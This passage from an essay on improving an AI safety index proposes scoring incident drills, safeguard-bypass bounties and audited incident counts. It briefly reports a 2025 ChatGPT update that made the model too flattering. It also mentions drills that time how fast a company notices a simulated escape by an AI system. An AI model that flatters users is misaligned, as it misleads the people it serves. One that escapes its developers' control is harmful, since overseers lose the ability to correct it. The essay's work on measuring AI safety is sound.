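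There is some evidence that AI companies already do this. Under Alibaba Cloud, the Future of Life Institute lists a full live emergency drill in the past year, round-the-clock emergency staff and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. It attributes these to the company survey, which Alibaba did not answer. They may belong to Z.ai, which did answer and which the institute credits with "meaningful incident-response infrastructure". OpenAI has withdrawn a model in a real incident, after a 2025 update made ChatGPT too flattering.

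A score should depend on how a drill went, not just whether one was held. In the producers' own study of the GHS Index, countries that had tested their plans in drills did no better against COVID-19 than those that hadn't. For AI, an index could record how long a company took to notice a simulated escape by an AI system, how long it took to shut the system down, and whether anyone outside the company observed the drill.

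Some AI companies already run another form of stress test by rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that reliably defeats its safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated GPT-5.5's protections against biological misuse. xAI's programme excludes unsafe behaviour by its models, and the institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. The index currently grades whether a programme exists and on what terms. Reporting how many experts tried, how long they took and how many succeeded would be more informative.

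Incident reports are harder to use fairly, because an index that marks companies down for reported incidents gives them a reason to look less carefully. The AI Safety Index partly offsets this by also grading incident reporting and how companies respond. Its reviewers credited Alibaba with handling its agent's behaviour properly. A legal duty to report would help more, because companies could no longer gain by withholding what they had found, though it would not reveal incidents they had failed to notice.

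An auditor could fill part of that gap by secretly staging 20 harmless violations during a company's tests and counting how many its staff caught. If they caught ten, the company probably notices about half of similar real violations, so the auditor could roughly double the company's reported total. Ledesma and colleagues corrected for unreported COVID-19 deaths in a similar way. The auditor would also need to know how many tests the company ran, to turn the total into a rate. Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits, which could become a way to collect these figures.

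Even good figures on small AI incidents would not let us estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Marani and colleagues' method for epidemics relied on a stable mix of small and large events. Nobody has found a similarly stable mix for AI incidents, and new models may be able to cause kinds of harm that earlier ones could not.

The figures could still show whether the grades are related to actual outcomes. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year and hopes to put pressure on companies through their reputations, so it has good reason to show that a better grade means a safer company. In each edition, it could name the incidents it expects to be less common at higher-graded companies, then report in the next edition whether they were. With only nine developers, distinguishing a useful index from a lucky one would probably take several years of such comparisons.
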